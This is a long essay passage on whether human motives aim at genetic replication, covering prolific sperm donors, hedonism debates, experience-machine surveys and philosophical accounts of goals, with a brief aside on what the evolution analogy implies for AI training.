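Some men have had very large numbers of children this way. The 63 sperm donors in *Sperm and oocyte donors' experiences of anonymous donation and subsequent contact* (2011) had donated between 1 and 950 times, with a median of 100, mainly for payment and because they wanted to help. BBC News' *Why are sperm donors having hundreds of children?* (2025) came after the discovery that one donor with a vast number of children carried a dangerous mutation. A sperm bank can multiply a man's offspring whether or not he wants very many.

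Other men wanted large numbers of children, or at least didn't mind having them. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, announced in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children. By his account, he first donated sperm to help a friend, and continued because the head of the clinic told him good donors were scarce and it was his civic duty. In 2023 a Dutch court banned a man with at least 550 children from donating to any more families, after he had misled parents about the number. His lawyer said he wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise conceive.

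A rich young Japanese man came closer to pursuing offspring for their own sake, because he paid to have them. He had at least 13 children by surrogate mothers in Thailand, and a Bangkok court gave him custody of them in 2018. He said he wanted a big family. The founder of a clinic he had used recalled that the man hoped for 10 to 15 babies a year and thought a large family would help him win elections.

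None of these men said he wanted more copies of his genes for their own sake. Their statements aren't very good evidence, since a donor who admitted to wanting this would alarm most clinics and parents. But helping people, feeling special, having a large family and gaining influence are all ordinary human motives, and they seem enough to explain what these men did. Even people who claim to care about their genetic fitness can mean something else. In one online discussion, a person who claimed to be close to maximising it explained that they cared about a bloodline but not about their mediocre eyesight, even though genetic fitness also includes the genes a person dislikes.

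### Why sperm banks have to pay

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares think the existence of paid sperm donors suggests that most people don't want genetic replication as such. *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that sperm banks pay donors rather than charge them. People compete far harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares add that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, although a few got partway there. Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco around 1700, reportedly had more than 800.

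A child conceived with a man's donated sperm adds as much to his inclusive fitness as a child he raises for 18 years. A man who wanted only to spread his genes should therefore be eager to donate sperm, and even willing to pay to do it.

One objection is that most men couldn't become sperm donors even if they wanted to. Pacey, Pennings and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men*, followed everyone who applied to the sperm bank Cryos in Denmark and the United States over two years. Only 444 of the 11,712 applicants (3.8 per cent) ended up with sperm that the bank could release. Accepted donors also had to go through months of tests, so the payment of about €65 to €70 per sample partly compensated them for their trouble.

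But more men dropped out than were rejected. Over half of the applicants, 6,431 of them, withdrew, stopped replying, missed an appointment or never returned a questionnaire. Men who wanted descendants above all else would presumably have completed the application. They could also have offered sperm through a website with no such tests. One site had 17,367 people looking for sperm and 5,299 men offering it at the time of Freeman and colleagues' survey.

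The argument works well against the idea that many men have an overriding wish to spread their genes, but less well against a limited wish that two children would satisfy. It also doesn't explain why the others don't donate. Some may worry about how a child they never meet will be brought up, or may want to pass on their values as well as their genes. These concerns suggest that they want more from having children than genetic replication, but a man could have them and still have a modest wish to replicate his genes.

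### Children without DNA

Another argument from Yudkowsky and Soares does apply to limited wishes. Suppose a future treatment replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person becomes immune to every illness and lives much longer, and their personality doesn't change. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would accept it once it was cheap and had proved reliable. They conclude that people like having children and families, and don't care about propagating their DNA.

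This is a clever test because it removes the DNA and keeps nearly everything that usually comes with it. The child still exists, loves her parents, and is recognisably herself. Surveys can't separate DNA from these other things as cleanly.

However, a mother who cares about her genes might still give them up to save her daughter from cancer. Her choice would show only that she cares more about her daughter's health. A better version would offer two equally effective treatments, one of which left the DNA alone. If parents didn't mind which one their child got, they would have no wish for genetic replication that losing the DNA could frustrate. If they would pay extra to keep the DNA, the amount would measure how much they cared, although some might pay because they didn't trust the new machinery.

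The argument also relies on a guess about how parents would react to such a treatment. Nobody has offered them one, and Yudkowsky and Soares present their view as an expectation. The guess is more plausible given the Dutch and Belgian patients who would accept a child without their genes for a small reduction in health risks. But those patients were choosing how to have a child, and parents might feel differently about altering one they already had.

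Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may care about passing on some of their traits. If the treatment's new machinery keeps the girl's red hair and her grandfather's nose, and she can pass them on to her own children, someone who wants family traits to continue has lost nothing. That person doesn't want genetic replication as such, since they would presumably be just as happy if the red hair came from a different gene.

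However, biologists often think of a gene as information, not as a particular molecule. If the machinery stores the same sequence in another chemical form, one could say it has copied the girl's genes rather than destroyed them. To avoid this objection, the machinery would have to produce the same person from a completely different set of instructions. It's harder to guess how parents would feel about that, partly because it's harder to imagine.

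Reversing the experiment avoids some of these problems. In 1951 doctors took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks, an American woman, and laboratories have been growing them ever since, making far more copies of her genes than grandchildren could carry. Hardly anyone would want this for themselves, even if it were free and harmless. Someone who replied that they wanted their genes copied in *people* would be admitting that they wanted more than copies.

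Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some of the people who try hardest to pass on their genes really want to beat the competition, and would compete just as hard over children without DNA. But they allow that a handful of people may care about their genes "in a robust way", so they are defending only the weak form of the claim about genes.

### Have people done what selection favoured?

Katja Grace objects to a different part of the story, arguing that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including rocks and ideas as well as genes. By that standard, humans may be doing astonishingly well. They don't have fifty children each, but they might spread to other stars and last for a very long time, even though their urges evolved for life 200,000 years ago.

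Critics reply that selection depends on *relative* fitness. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 carry a variant, and they leave 0.9 children each on average while everyone else leaves 0.8. The next generation has 810 people, of whom 90 are carriers. The variant has spread from 10 per cent to 11.1 per cent of the population, even though the population is dying out. This process does not favour traits for helping the population last. If humanity does last, a better explanation may be that survival is useful for almost any goal, so creatures with almost any goal would try to survive.

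Another reply is that the question has no right answer. Throughout the history of animals, the things that selection made more common were both genes made of DNA and lasting patterns, so the past fits either description equally well. People who replaced their DNA would fail by the first description but might succeed by the second. This reply weakens Grace's argument, but it equally weakens the suggestion that children without DNA would be a defeat for natural selection.

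Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, argues from human numbers. There are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell argues that our species shouldn't have been so successful if human brains were badly out of line with genetic fitness. The obvious objection is that people now have far fewer children than they could. Population size is also an odd measure of what selection favours, since a genetic variant gains nothing on its rivals when everyone's numbers double. And if numbers are what matter, the most successful organism is probably *Pelagibacter*, a tiny ocean bacterium with around 10²⁸ cells, though by weight plants would be the most successful.

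Cannell is right that human drives worked extremely well for a long time, but he and Grace are both describing results. A bacterium can multiply, and a rock can last for a billion years, without wanting anything. So even if they are right about how well humans have done, people might still not care about their genes.

These writers disagree about evolution largely because they disagree about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if training gives an AI something like friendliness, it may eventually pursue versions of friendliness that are as worthless to us as sex with contraception is for genetic fitness. Critics think the comparison is poor because evolution could only shape the brain's inborn rewards and ways of learning, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to value. Training, they argue, adjusts the network that does the thinking, and this network can learn what people value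 while it is still being trained. Defenders of the comparison answer that training is also blind, because it keeps small changes that improve the score, whatever goals they produce. The human case does show that a process can select for something without producing minds that want it, even when those minds understand it. It can't settle how often this will happen in AI, because that depends on how AI training works.

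### Does selection maximise anything?

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch doubts that selection generally pushes towards a goal. Everyone else in this argument assumes that it does, whether the goal is fitness, numbers or persistence. Birch finds problems with four versions of the idea. In two of them, selection raises the average fitness of a population, and in the other two, it leads each organism to do what is best for its own fitness. In each pair, one version is about where evolution stops and the other is about which way it is heading.

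Selection alone can lower average fitness. In a forest, for example, taller trees take light from their neighbours, so genes for height spread. Once all the trees are tall, none gets more light than before, but each has put energy into its trunk that could have gone into seeds.

Individuals don't always end up with the best available traits either, as sickle-cell disease shows. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause the disease. Suppose children with one copy always survive, 85 per cent of those with none do, and those with two all die. Selection then holds the variant at about 13 per cent of the gene pool, where 76 per cent of newborns have no protection and about one in 59 has the disease. The population stays there because parents with one copy can't ensure that each child inherits exactly one.

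A famous theorem that R. A. Fisher published in 1930 seems to say that fitness must rise. In a simple form, it is

Δ*W* = *V* / *W*

where *W* is average fitness, Δ*W* is a change in it, and *V* is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from genes whose effects simply add up. *V* can't be negative, so Δ*W* can't be either. But Δ*W* isn't the whole change. It leaves out any change in how much each gene contributes to fitness, and selection itself often causes such changes. A gene for height helps a tree a great deal among short trees and much less among tall ones. The theorem is true, but Birch argues that it doesn't show selection driving fitness upwards.

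Some theorists reply that such obstacles are temporary, and that new mutations will eventually overcome them. Birch thinks this depends on whether the environment stays the same for long enough and whether the right mutations occur. He suggests that biologists should stop looking for a universal law and instead show that these conditions held for particular traits.

If he is right, it's misleading to say that a couple who use contraception are failing at a task that selection set for them, or that a species that reaches the stars is completing it. The claim that brains don't care about genetic replication doesn't depend on there being such a task, or on selection maximising anything.

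## Are feelings the source of our goals or the thing we are after?

Most of the infertile couples who wanted a genetic child didn't mainly want copies of their genes. A cynic might add that they didn't really want a child either, only the happiness they expected a child to bring. That seems plausible if feelings give people their goals, because good feelings may then be all that anyone wants.

This view is called psychological hedonism. In its usual form, it is the claim that people's only final goals are their own pleasure and freedom from pain, and that they want everything else as a means to these. Philosophers often credit it to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1780 that people live "under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, distinguishes two ways pleasure could govern people.

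### Two kinds of hedonism

Suppose a man drives a sick neighbour to hospital every week because he wants her to get better. According to what Garson calls inferential hedonism, he wants this only because he desires pleasure and has inferred that her recovery would please him. On this view, if he stopped believing it would please him, he would stop wanting her to get better.

According to reinforcement hedonism, a person may want someone else to recover for the other's own sake, while pleasure explains why the desire lasts. Desires persist if they are accompanied by pleasure or relief from pain and fade otherwise, whatever the person believes about the connection. Garson compares this to natural selection, with a person's desires as the population and pleasure and pain determining which survive.

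The cynic is wrong to infer that whatever sustains a desire must be its object. Natural selection kept the taste for sugar because it helped people have children, but people with this taste want sugar. Similarly, pleasure could sustain a man's desire for his neighbour's recovery without being what he desires.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued in 1726 that people often get pleasure from something because they already want the thing itself. A football fan enjoys a win because she wanted her team to win. If she had wanted only the enjoyment, it's hard to see why the win would have given her any. So someone can enjoy getting what they want without having wanted the enjoyment. This doesn't explain every pleasure, since newborn babies enjoy sweetness before they have had a chance to want it.

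Garson finds support for reinforcement hedonism in Dickinson's work on how animals revise their goals. When Dickinson gagged on the watermelon, nausea removed the goal he had been pursuing all morning, which was the watermelon itself. But an inferential hedonist could say that Dickinson had wanted the enjoyment of eating watermelon, and gave up when he learned there would be none. Garson accepts that experiments like this fit both theories, so he turns to evolution for a separate reason to reject inferential hedonism.

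### A parent who only wants relief

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson ask which motives natural selection would have given human parents, whose children need years of care. It could have made the child's welfare a final goal. It could instead have given parents no final goals except their own good feelings, and made them feel terrible whenever their child was in trouble. Or it could have given them both motives.

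Sober and Wilson compare these designs by whether the necessary genetic variants were available, how much energy each design uses, and how reliably each gets parents to look after their children. They see little difference in the first two. Both kinds of parent need a mind with beliefs and desires, and wanting someone else to eat shouldn't burn more calories than wanting to eat. The comparison therefore depends on which kind of parent is more reliable.

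A parent who cares directly about her child notices that the child needs help and wants to give it. A parent who cares only about her own feelings must also become distressed before she wants to help, because her aim is to end the distress. Sober and Wilson argue that the distress will sometimes fail to appear or be too weak to make her act.

Suppose both kinds of parent notice 98 per cent of their child's needs, and that noticing causes enough distress to make the relief-seeking parent help 95 per cent of the time. The direct parent then fails 2 times in 100. The relief-seeking parent helps in 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 of cases, and so fails about 7 times in 100. These figures are invented, but the difference could matter a great deal. If a child has 1,000 serious needs while growing up, and one missed need in 1,000 is fatal, about 2 per cent of the direct parents' children would die from neglect,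 compared with about 7 per cent of the relief-seeking parents' children.

However, this calculation assumes that the direct parent always acts on what she notices. The philosopher Edouard Machery has pointed out that a parent who wants her child to be well for its own sake also has other final goals, and something has to make sure the child usually comes first. So the direct route also has a link that can fail, between believing that the child needs help and wanting to help strongly enough to do it. The table shows what happens if this link also works 95 per cent of the time.

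| What moves the parent | How often noticing leads to helping | Needs that go unmet |
|---|---|---|
| The child's welfare, which always comes first | 100% | 2.0% |
| Relief from her own distress | 95% | 6.9% |
| The child's welfare, which usually comes first | 95% | 6.9% |
| Both, if they fail independently | 99.75% | 2.2% |

If the links are equally good, the direct parent has no advantage, but a parent with both motives still does much better than one with either alone. Sober and Wilson favour this combination. The benefit depends on the two motives failing at different times. If exhaustion makes a parent both less caring and less distressed, the second motive is a poor backup. Backups also have drawbacks, and selection often doesn't produce them. Humans, for example, have no spare heart or liver.

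### Fear, colic and beliefs that won't budge

That last point comes from Stich's *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), the best-known criticism of the argument. Stich also points out that selection often produces behaviour through feelings. People could have evolved a final desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Instead they evolved fear, and they fear a tiger much more than a stubbed toe. If feelings are reliable enough to make people avoid tigers, they may also be reliable enough to make parents care for their babies.

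Fear also shows that a feeling can produce a goal without being what the goal is about. A frightened hiker wants to get away from the bear, and she would rather run than take a pill that removed her fear but left her standing there. Likewise, distress could make a mother want her baby to be well for the baby's sake. She wouldn't be a hedonist, but she would fail as often as the relief-seeking parent because she depends on the same distress. So the arithmetic counts against any motive that depends on a feeling, hedonistic or not, even though parents plainly do get upset when their children suffer.

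Stich takes another of Sober and Wilson's arguments more seriously. The relief-seeking parent helps because she believes that helping will make her feel better, and experience can change that belief. Suppose she spends three hours walking up and down with a baby who has colic, and at the end the baby is still screaming and she feels worse than when she started. She might decide that she should have tried something else, but if it keeps happening, she might conclude that helping doesn't make her feel better and buy earplugs instead. A parent who loses this belief may stop looking after her child altogether, whereas one who sometimes fails to feel distress will neglect her child only occasionally.

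Stich answers that the belief may be one that evidence can't easily remove. On Noam Chomsky's theory of language, for example, people follow grammatical rules that they can't describe, and someone with completely mistaken ideas about those rules will still speak normally. If parents had an equally fixed assumption that they would feel bad unless they helped their child, they would be as dependable as parents who cared directly, though their help would still be only a means to feeling better. Stich doesn't claim that parents are actually like this. He objects that Sober and Wilson assume the crucial belief is open to revision, when cognitive science has found belief-like states that aren't.

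Garson replies that the fixed assumption is one more part that can go wrong. A mutation might stop it from developing, and over many generations even a slight difference in reliability could matter. That's true, but nobody has counted the parts in either design, and the direct parent also needs something to put the child ahead of her other goals.

Armin Schulz reassessed the dispute in 2011 and concluded that Sober and Wilson's case survives Stich's objections. Garson, who cites this reassessment, treats the argument as one piece of evidence to combine with evidence from psychology and neuroscience. But in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?* (2013), Schulz describes an impasse in the evolutionary debate over egoistic minds. If selection can produce a relief-seeking parent who behaves exactly like a devoted one, reliability gives no reason to expect one over the other.

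Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, argue that a desire to help others for their own sake is adaptive when it is reliably useful from one generation to the next, so that nobody needs to learn it. Parental love seems a good candidate for such a desire, because babies have always needed care.

There may also be a better argument that Sober and Wilson didn't use. In one version of the relief-seeking design that Stich describes, a parent has to know that she feels bad, know why, and believe that helping will stop the feeling. Many animals look after their young, and they probably don't all have such beliefs about their own feelings. If human parents inherited their motives from animals like these, the relief-seeking design may have been less readily available than Sober and Wilson assume. This isn't decisive, since those animals may care for their young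 through drives too simple to count as desires.

### How a means becomes an end

Even someone who began life wanting only good feelings might come to want other things for their own sake. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, imagines a teenager, Tom, who runs every day because he wants to make the US Olympic team. He eventually realises that he will never be fast enough, but still wants to run every day, though he doesn't think it's a good way to get anything else. Stich also imagines a girl, Emma, who obeys her community's moral rules because she thinks God will punish her if she doesn't. She later loses this belief but still wants to follow some of the rules. In both cases, an instrumental goal has become a final one.

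Tom may expect to enjoy his run, or to feel bad if he misses it. A hedonist would say he must, but that expectation isn't enough to make enjoyment his goal. Under reinforcement hedonism, his enjoyment can keep the habit going while what he wants is to run.

Stich uses these examples to suggest that some concern for others may come from culture. If selection gave people a tendency to adopt local rules as final goals, then people whose local rules require helping each other will come to want to help for its own sake. This might not happen everywhere. The psychologist Daniel Batson has run dozens of experiments designed to rule out selfish explanations for helping, but nearly all the participants were American college students, and Stich isn't entirely convinced that Batson has ruled out every such explanation even for them.

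### The experience machine

The most famous argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1974 and revised in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes both versions. In the thought experiment, a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you. Once connected, you won't remember choosing to connect. Everyone else can connect too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Would you connect for the rest of your life?

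If people wanted only their own pleasure and believed the machine would give them more of it, they should say yes. Most say no, so they seem to want something besides pleasure.

Philosophers have mostly used the machine against a different view, that only feelings can make a person's life go well or badly. That view is about what is good for people, while psychological hedonism is about what they want, so an objection to the experiment can be serious for one debate and matter much less for the other.

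Several researchers have asked ordinary people this question. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave first-year philosophy and marketing students the 1974 version, in which people connect for two years at a time. Of the 79 who answered, 66 preferred reality. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version and also asked about a pill that gives people more pleasure but leaves them in the real world.

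In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment by asking students to imagine that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and whether they wanted to leave. In one version real life would be worse, and only 3 of 24 students chose it. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. On this view, people refuse Nozick's machine mainly because they don't want to give up the life they know, whether or not it is real.

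Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking students to decide for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine. In this version, a small majority chose the machine.

| Scenario | Chose the less pleasant option |
|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| Nozick's machine, shorter version (Hindriks and Douven) | 71% |
| A pill instead of a machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 47% |
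| A stranger who has lived half his life in the machine (Weijers) | 45% |
| Leaving a machine for a worse real life (De Brigard) | 13% |

Weijers used intermediate versions to find out what caused the gap between 84 and 45 per cent. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger for 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds for another 12. The status quo seems to matter, but so do other things. Weijers concludes that the fairest version provides no strong evidence for or against the view that only feelings make a life go well. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still favours explanations such as status quo bias and aversion to risk, and adds that some people find meaning in virtual worlds like Second Life.

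### What survives the status quo objection

The status quo objection is a good reason to doubt that people value reality as such, but it does much less to support psychological hedonism. Someone who turns down a more pleasant life because they are attached to the one they have still wants something besides pleasure. This counts against psychological hedonism even if the attachment is irrational, because the theory is about what people actually want, whether or not it is rational to want it.

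The philosopher Basil Smith has suggested that people may be trying to keep their relationships. *Experience machine experiments*, a later survey, investigated this idea. When Guido Löhr put the question to philosophers in 2018, one answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Another said that his girlfriend would be sad. Researchers who study well-being treat such answers as mistakes, because the question is supposed to be only about what would be good for the person choosing. But they are some of the most informative answers anyone gave about what people want.

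The pill is useful for the same reason. It doesn't take anyone away from their family or from reality, yet 47 per cent of people still turned down the extra pleasure. Perhaps they wanted their feelings to suit what was happening in their lives. Even the 3 students who chose a worse real life over De Brigard's machine count against the claim that *everyone* wants only pleasure.

Some of the refusals are weaker evidence against hedonism. About a third of the students who turned down Weijers's machine rejected part of the story, for example because they thought the machine might break down. Without those students, about 44 of 57, or 77 per cent, still chose reality. Another 9 per cent of the refusals came from students who thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, a reason a hedonist could also give. All the students were answering a questionnaire, and nobody knows how many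 of them would refuse a working machine.

A hedonist can also say that people refuse because the thought of connecting upsets them, and they want to avoid being upset. People put off the dentist for this sort of reason, even though it means more pain later. This could explain some refusals. But the person who mentioned his girlfriend's sadness didn't mention his own. To explain answers like his, the hedonist has to assume a desire for pleasure that people aren't aware of.

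*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) presents a subtler case for hedonism about well-being. Silverstein thinks pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. Perhaps people came to care about reality because those who kept track of it usually ended up happier. This would explain where the desire came from, but people who have it want reality even when they believe the experience machine would make them happier. As an account of motivation, this looks more like reinforcement hedonism than the view that pleasure is all we want.

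### Is it always pleasure that keeps a desire alive?

Reinforcement hedonism is easier to believe than inferential hedonism, but it is still a strong claim because it requires pleasure and relief from pain to be the *only* things that sustain final goals. Garson considers this its most serious problem and doesn't claim to rule out other mechanisms. Habit might sustain some goals, and so might the tendency Stich describes to adopt local rules.

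Garson also says it would undermine the theory if a single brain signal produced both the pleasure and the strengthening of the desire, because the pleasure would then accompany the strengthening without causing it. Experiments that separate "wanting" from "liking" suggest that something like this could happen. Some patients with Parkinson's disease, for example, compulsively take more of their medication without greatly enjoying it. Garson replies that nobody has documented a person who strongly wants something while expecting no pleasure from it.

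If "pleasure" means whatever strengthens a desire, the theory is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. Garson admits he has no precise definition of pleasure and leaves it to neuroscientists to find one.

### A parent's love

A harder choice than Nozick's would test what parents want. Suppose a parent has a seriously ill child. The parent can have the child cured but will be told by mistake that the child has died, or can let the child die but will believe for the rest of their life that the child is happy and living abroad.

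A parent who wanted only good feelings would let the child die. Most parents would presumably choose the cure, although there don't seem to be any surveys of this. The hedonist's best reply is that letting the child die would feel unbearable at the moment of choosing. But that moment would be short, while the grief after the cure would last for decades, so someone who cared only about their own feelings would have good reason to endure that moment.

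Reinforcement hedonism allows the parent to choose the cure, because the child's life can be a final goal. But it also implies that love would fade if it never again brought pleasure or relief. Severe depression might test this. If a depressed mother had felt no pleasure for months but still wanted her child to be well, pleasure couldn't be sustaining that wish from day to day. A reinforcement hedonist could answer that desires take a long time to fade, or that looking after the child relieves her anxiety. Researchers could follow depressed parents to see whether their concern for their children weakens as their pleasure does.

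### Success after death

A botanist of 80 might spend her last years planting an oak wood that will take a century to mature. She would never see the mature wood, so she couldn't be working for the pleasure of seeing it. An inferential hedonist would say that she wants the satisfaction of planting, or of believing that the wood will grow. If so, she would lose nothing she wanted if every seedling died, as long as her assistants convinced her that they had all survived. But if she goes out to check the seedlings herself, even though she may find bad news, that suggests she wants the trees.

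Reinforcement hedonism has to explain how pleasure can sustain a desire that the botanist will never satisfy. Garson's answer is that people can enjoy *imagining* that they have what they want. A monk can want sex all his life without ever having it, and Garson thinks the desire lasts because the monk enjoys the thought. In the same way, the botanist goes on wanting the full-grown wood because she enjoys picturing it. The theory implies that if picturing it stopped giving her pleasure, she would eventually stop wanting it, though a resolution or a habit might keep her planting for a while.

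A man could in principle take the same pleasure in imagining copies of his genes spreading long after his death, and so keep genetic replication as a final goal. Reinforcement hedonism doesn't rule out any goal that someone can enjoy thinking about. To explain why so few people seem to have this one, we need to know why most people enjoy the thought of a grandchild but not the thought of more copies of their genes.

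## What counts as a genuine goal

Whether human brains "care" about genetic replication depends partly on what counts as having a goal, and philosophers have defended four ideas about this. Having a goal might only mean behaving as if one had it. In that sense, a swallow flying south in autumn could be trying both to get somewhere warm, as most people would say, and to maximise its fitness, as an evolutionary biologist might say. Or a goal might have to be something the brain represents, something the brain treats as a reward, or something a person would endorse on reflection.

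### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal is a good way to predict what it will do. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) describes the three kinds of prediction he distinguishes: from a thing's physics, from what it is designed to do, and from its beliefs and goals. Nobody could use the physics of a friend's brain to predict where she will be at one o'clock, but the prediction is much easier if you know she wants a sandwich and thinks the café sells them.

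The best argument for this view is that such predictions work, even though the person making them knows almost nothing about what is happening in the friend's head. The view also avoids drawing a sharp line between creatures that really have goals and creatures that only seem to. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no such line, because most biological attributes come in degrees.

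Genuine goals are hard to identify, mainly because many different goals predict the same behaviour. A monkey climbing towards ripe figs could be after sweetness, sugar, energy or descendants. The best goal to attribute also depends on what one wants to predict. Assuming that a friend wants something sweet is a good way to predict what she will order for dessert. A biologist might instead assume that animals try to leave as many descendants as possible to predict how the number of eggs in a nest varies with the food supply, though that assumption is a poor guide to what the friend will order.

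Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends predictions like the one about eggs. All models contain fictions, such as perfectly straight lines and infinitely distant light sources, and Gardner thinks an animal that pursues fitness is a similarly useful fiction. People also solve some logical problems much better when the problems are about agents with goals.

But these predictions work because of past selection, whatever the animal wants now. Worker honeybees, for example, eat eggs that other workers have laid. A biologist might say they do this because they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. Okasha points out that the bee doesn't really want anything, and that "goal" here means the evolutionary function of the behaviour.

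Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, argues that people should be wary of this way of thinking because it is especially hard to give up. Dennett had complained that critics gave no examples of biologists whom it had misled. Bourrat and Barron offer the example of biologists who believed that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, and so overlooked that the workers collectively control the queen.

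### One body, several purposes

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha separates two kinds of "agential thinking". Type 1 treats an organism as an agent that pursues fitness. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as an agent, as when people say that Mother Nature chose a trait. Okasha thinks that Type 1 thinking is often reasonable but that Type 2 tends to cause confusion. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees, because Type 2 thinking encourages people to believe that evolution is working toward a goal.

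Even organisms must meet a condition that Okasha calls unity of purpose. Their traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. Organisms usually come close to meeting this condition because they have evolved ways to suppress conflict between their genes, but there are exceptions.

In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that prevents them from producing any sperm with a Y. A normal male with ten offspring passes his X chromosome only to his daughters, who number about five. Suppose a male with the variant produces so few sperm that he has only eight offspring. All eight are daughters who carry his X chromosome. The variant spreads, even though it reduces his number of offspring. His courtship helps him reproduce, but his sperm production benefits one chromosome at the expense of his other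 genes.

A parasite can also make an organism's behaviour serve more than one goal. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the top, which makes a sheep more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The same ant also forages normally, so a biologist who assumed that all its behaviour served one goal would struggle to explain what it does.

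It is similarly hard to say what would count as replicating a person's genes. Suppose a girl has a half-brother with the same mother and a different father. If she helps him, she will have one fewer child and he will have three more. A gene that she inherited from her mother has a one-in-two chance of being in him too. For that gene, the benefit in Hamilton's rule is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the loss of 1. A gene that she inherited from her father has almost no chance of being in him, so the benefit for that gene is about zero. Averaged across both kinds of gene, *r* is 0.25 and the benefit is 0.75, so under the rule she shouldn't help. But some genes have different effects depending on which parent they came from, and selection can push these in opposite directions. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people have a maternal self and a paternal self that are often in conflict,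 an idea Okasha calls interesting but speculative.

Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, thinks Okasha overstates the importance of unity to agency. People have conflicting goals all the time, and we stop treating them as agents only in extreme cases. Wilson also points out that one can usually keep describing an organism as an agent by adding to the story. If a plant's mitochondrial genes stop it from making pollen, for example, one can say that the plant "tolerates" them. This is a fair criticism of Okasha, but it makes the problem with as-if goals worse, because someone who can always add to the story never has to give up the goal they first attributed to the organism.

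### An "empty concept"?

Some biologists hold the stronger view that all organisms, including bacteria and plants, really are agents, and that neither internal mechanisms nor natural selection can explain their agency. In *Biological agency* (Journal of Evolutionary Biology, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that agency in this sense is an "empty concept".

They argue that we can't test which goal such an agent has. An organism may reliably reach some state from many starting points without having it as a goal. Animals reliably reach death, for example, and nobody thinks death is their goal. We also can't go by what looks good for the animal. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. We can find out whether this is adaptive by counting their offspring, but then the explanation comes from natural selection.

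DiFrisco and Gawne think talk of goals can properly refer either to adaptation or to a goal that a brain represents, which only some animals have. They object much less to biologists who openly use "agent" as a metaphor for selection, so their critique mostly doesn't apply to Gardner's kind of modelling. But it implies that a swallow's "goal" of fitness and a person's goal of eating cake are different sorts of fact, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

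In a response to the critique, Ball accepts that such bold claims about agency would need strong evidence, but complains that the critics attacked a broad target. The argument was still going on when Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reported on it in July.

Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. They think something is a candidate for having goals if it can keep itself going and reproduce after someone moves it to a random place in its normal environment. Beekeepers routinely move whole honeybee colonies, which go on to thrive. A human gene fails this test, because the cell generally wouldn't copy it if it landed in a random place in the nucleus. So by their test, even a gene doesn't have genetic replication as a goal, though Bourrat and Barron think it can be useful shorthand to say that genes try to spread.

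The ethologist David McFarland took the most extreme position, arguing that not even human behaviour is genuinely directed at goals. If he was right, brains don't care about genetic replication or about more familiar things such as children and cake.

### What is a craving about?

DiFrisco and Gawne allow that brains can represent goals, but this leaves open what makes a brain state represent one thing and not another. Papineau, in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, rejects the simplest answer, that a desire is for whatever it brings about, because desires also have unintended consequences. For example, a craving for chocolate may make someone fat without being a craving to be fat.

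In the 1980s, Papineau, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories that use selection to pick out which of a desire's consequences the desire is for. In *Teleosemántica e indeterminación*, Papineau (1998) says that a thing has the biological purpose of doing Y if it is here now because selection favoured earlier versions of it for doing Y. A desire is then for the result it has the purpose of producing.

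The best argument for these theories is that they allow for failure. A heart that has stopped beating still has the purpose of pumping blood. Similarly, a salmon can be heading for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. This is hard to explain by looking only at what the salmon does, since it never arrives.

However, selection favoured the craving for sweetness because of a series of results, from eating sugar to getting energy to having children. Okasha points out that if the last result in such a chain increases fitness, the earlier results that lead to it do too, so which one we call *the* function is partly a matter of convention. It seems we could equally say that anyone who wants cake wants to reproduce. Papineau, Millikan and Dretske each have a way to avoid this conclusion.

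According to Papineau, people make decisions by combining desires with beliefs, and a desire is for the result it is supposed to produce when combined with beliefs. Someone who wants cake uses beliefs about where to buy it, not beliefs about how cake will affect how many grandchildren they have. Papineau adds that people keep eating chocolate even when they know it doesn't help them reproduce, unlike the fitness-seekers Yudkowsky imagined.

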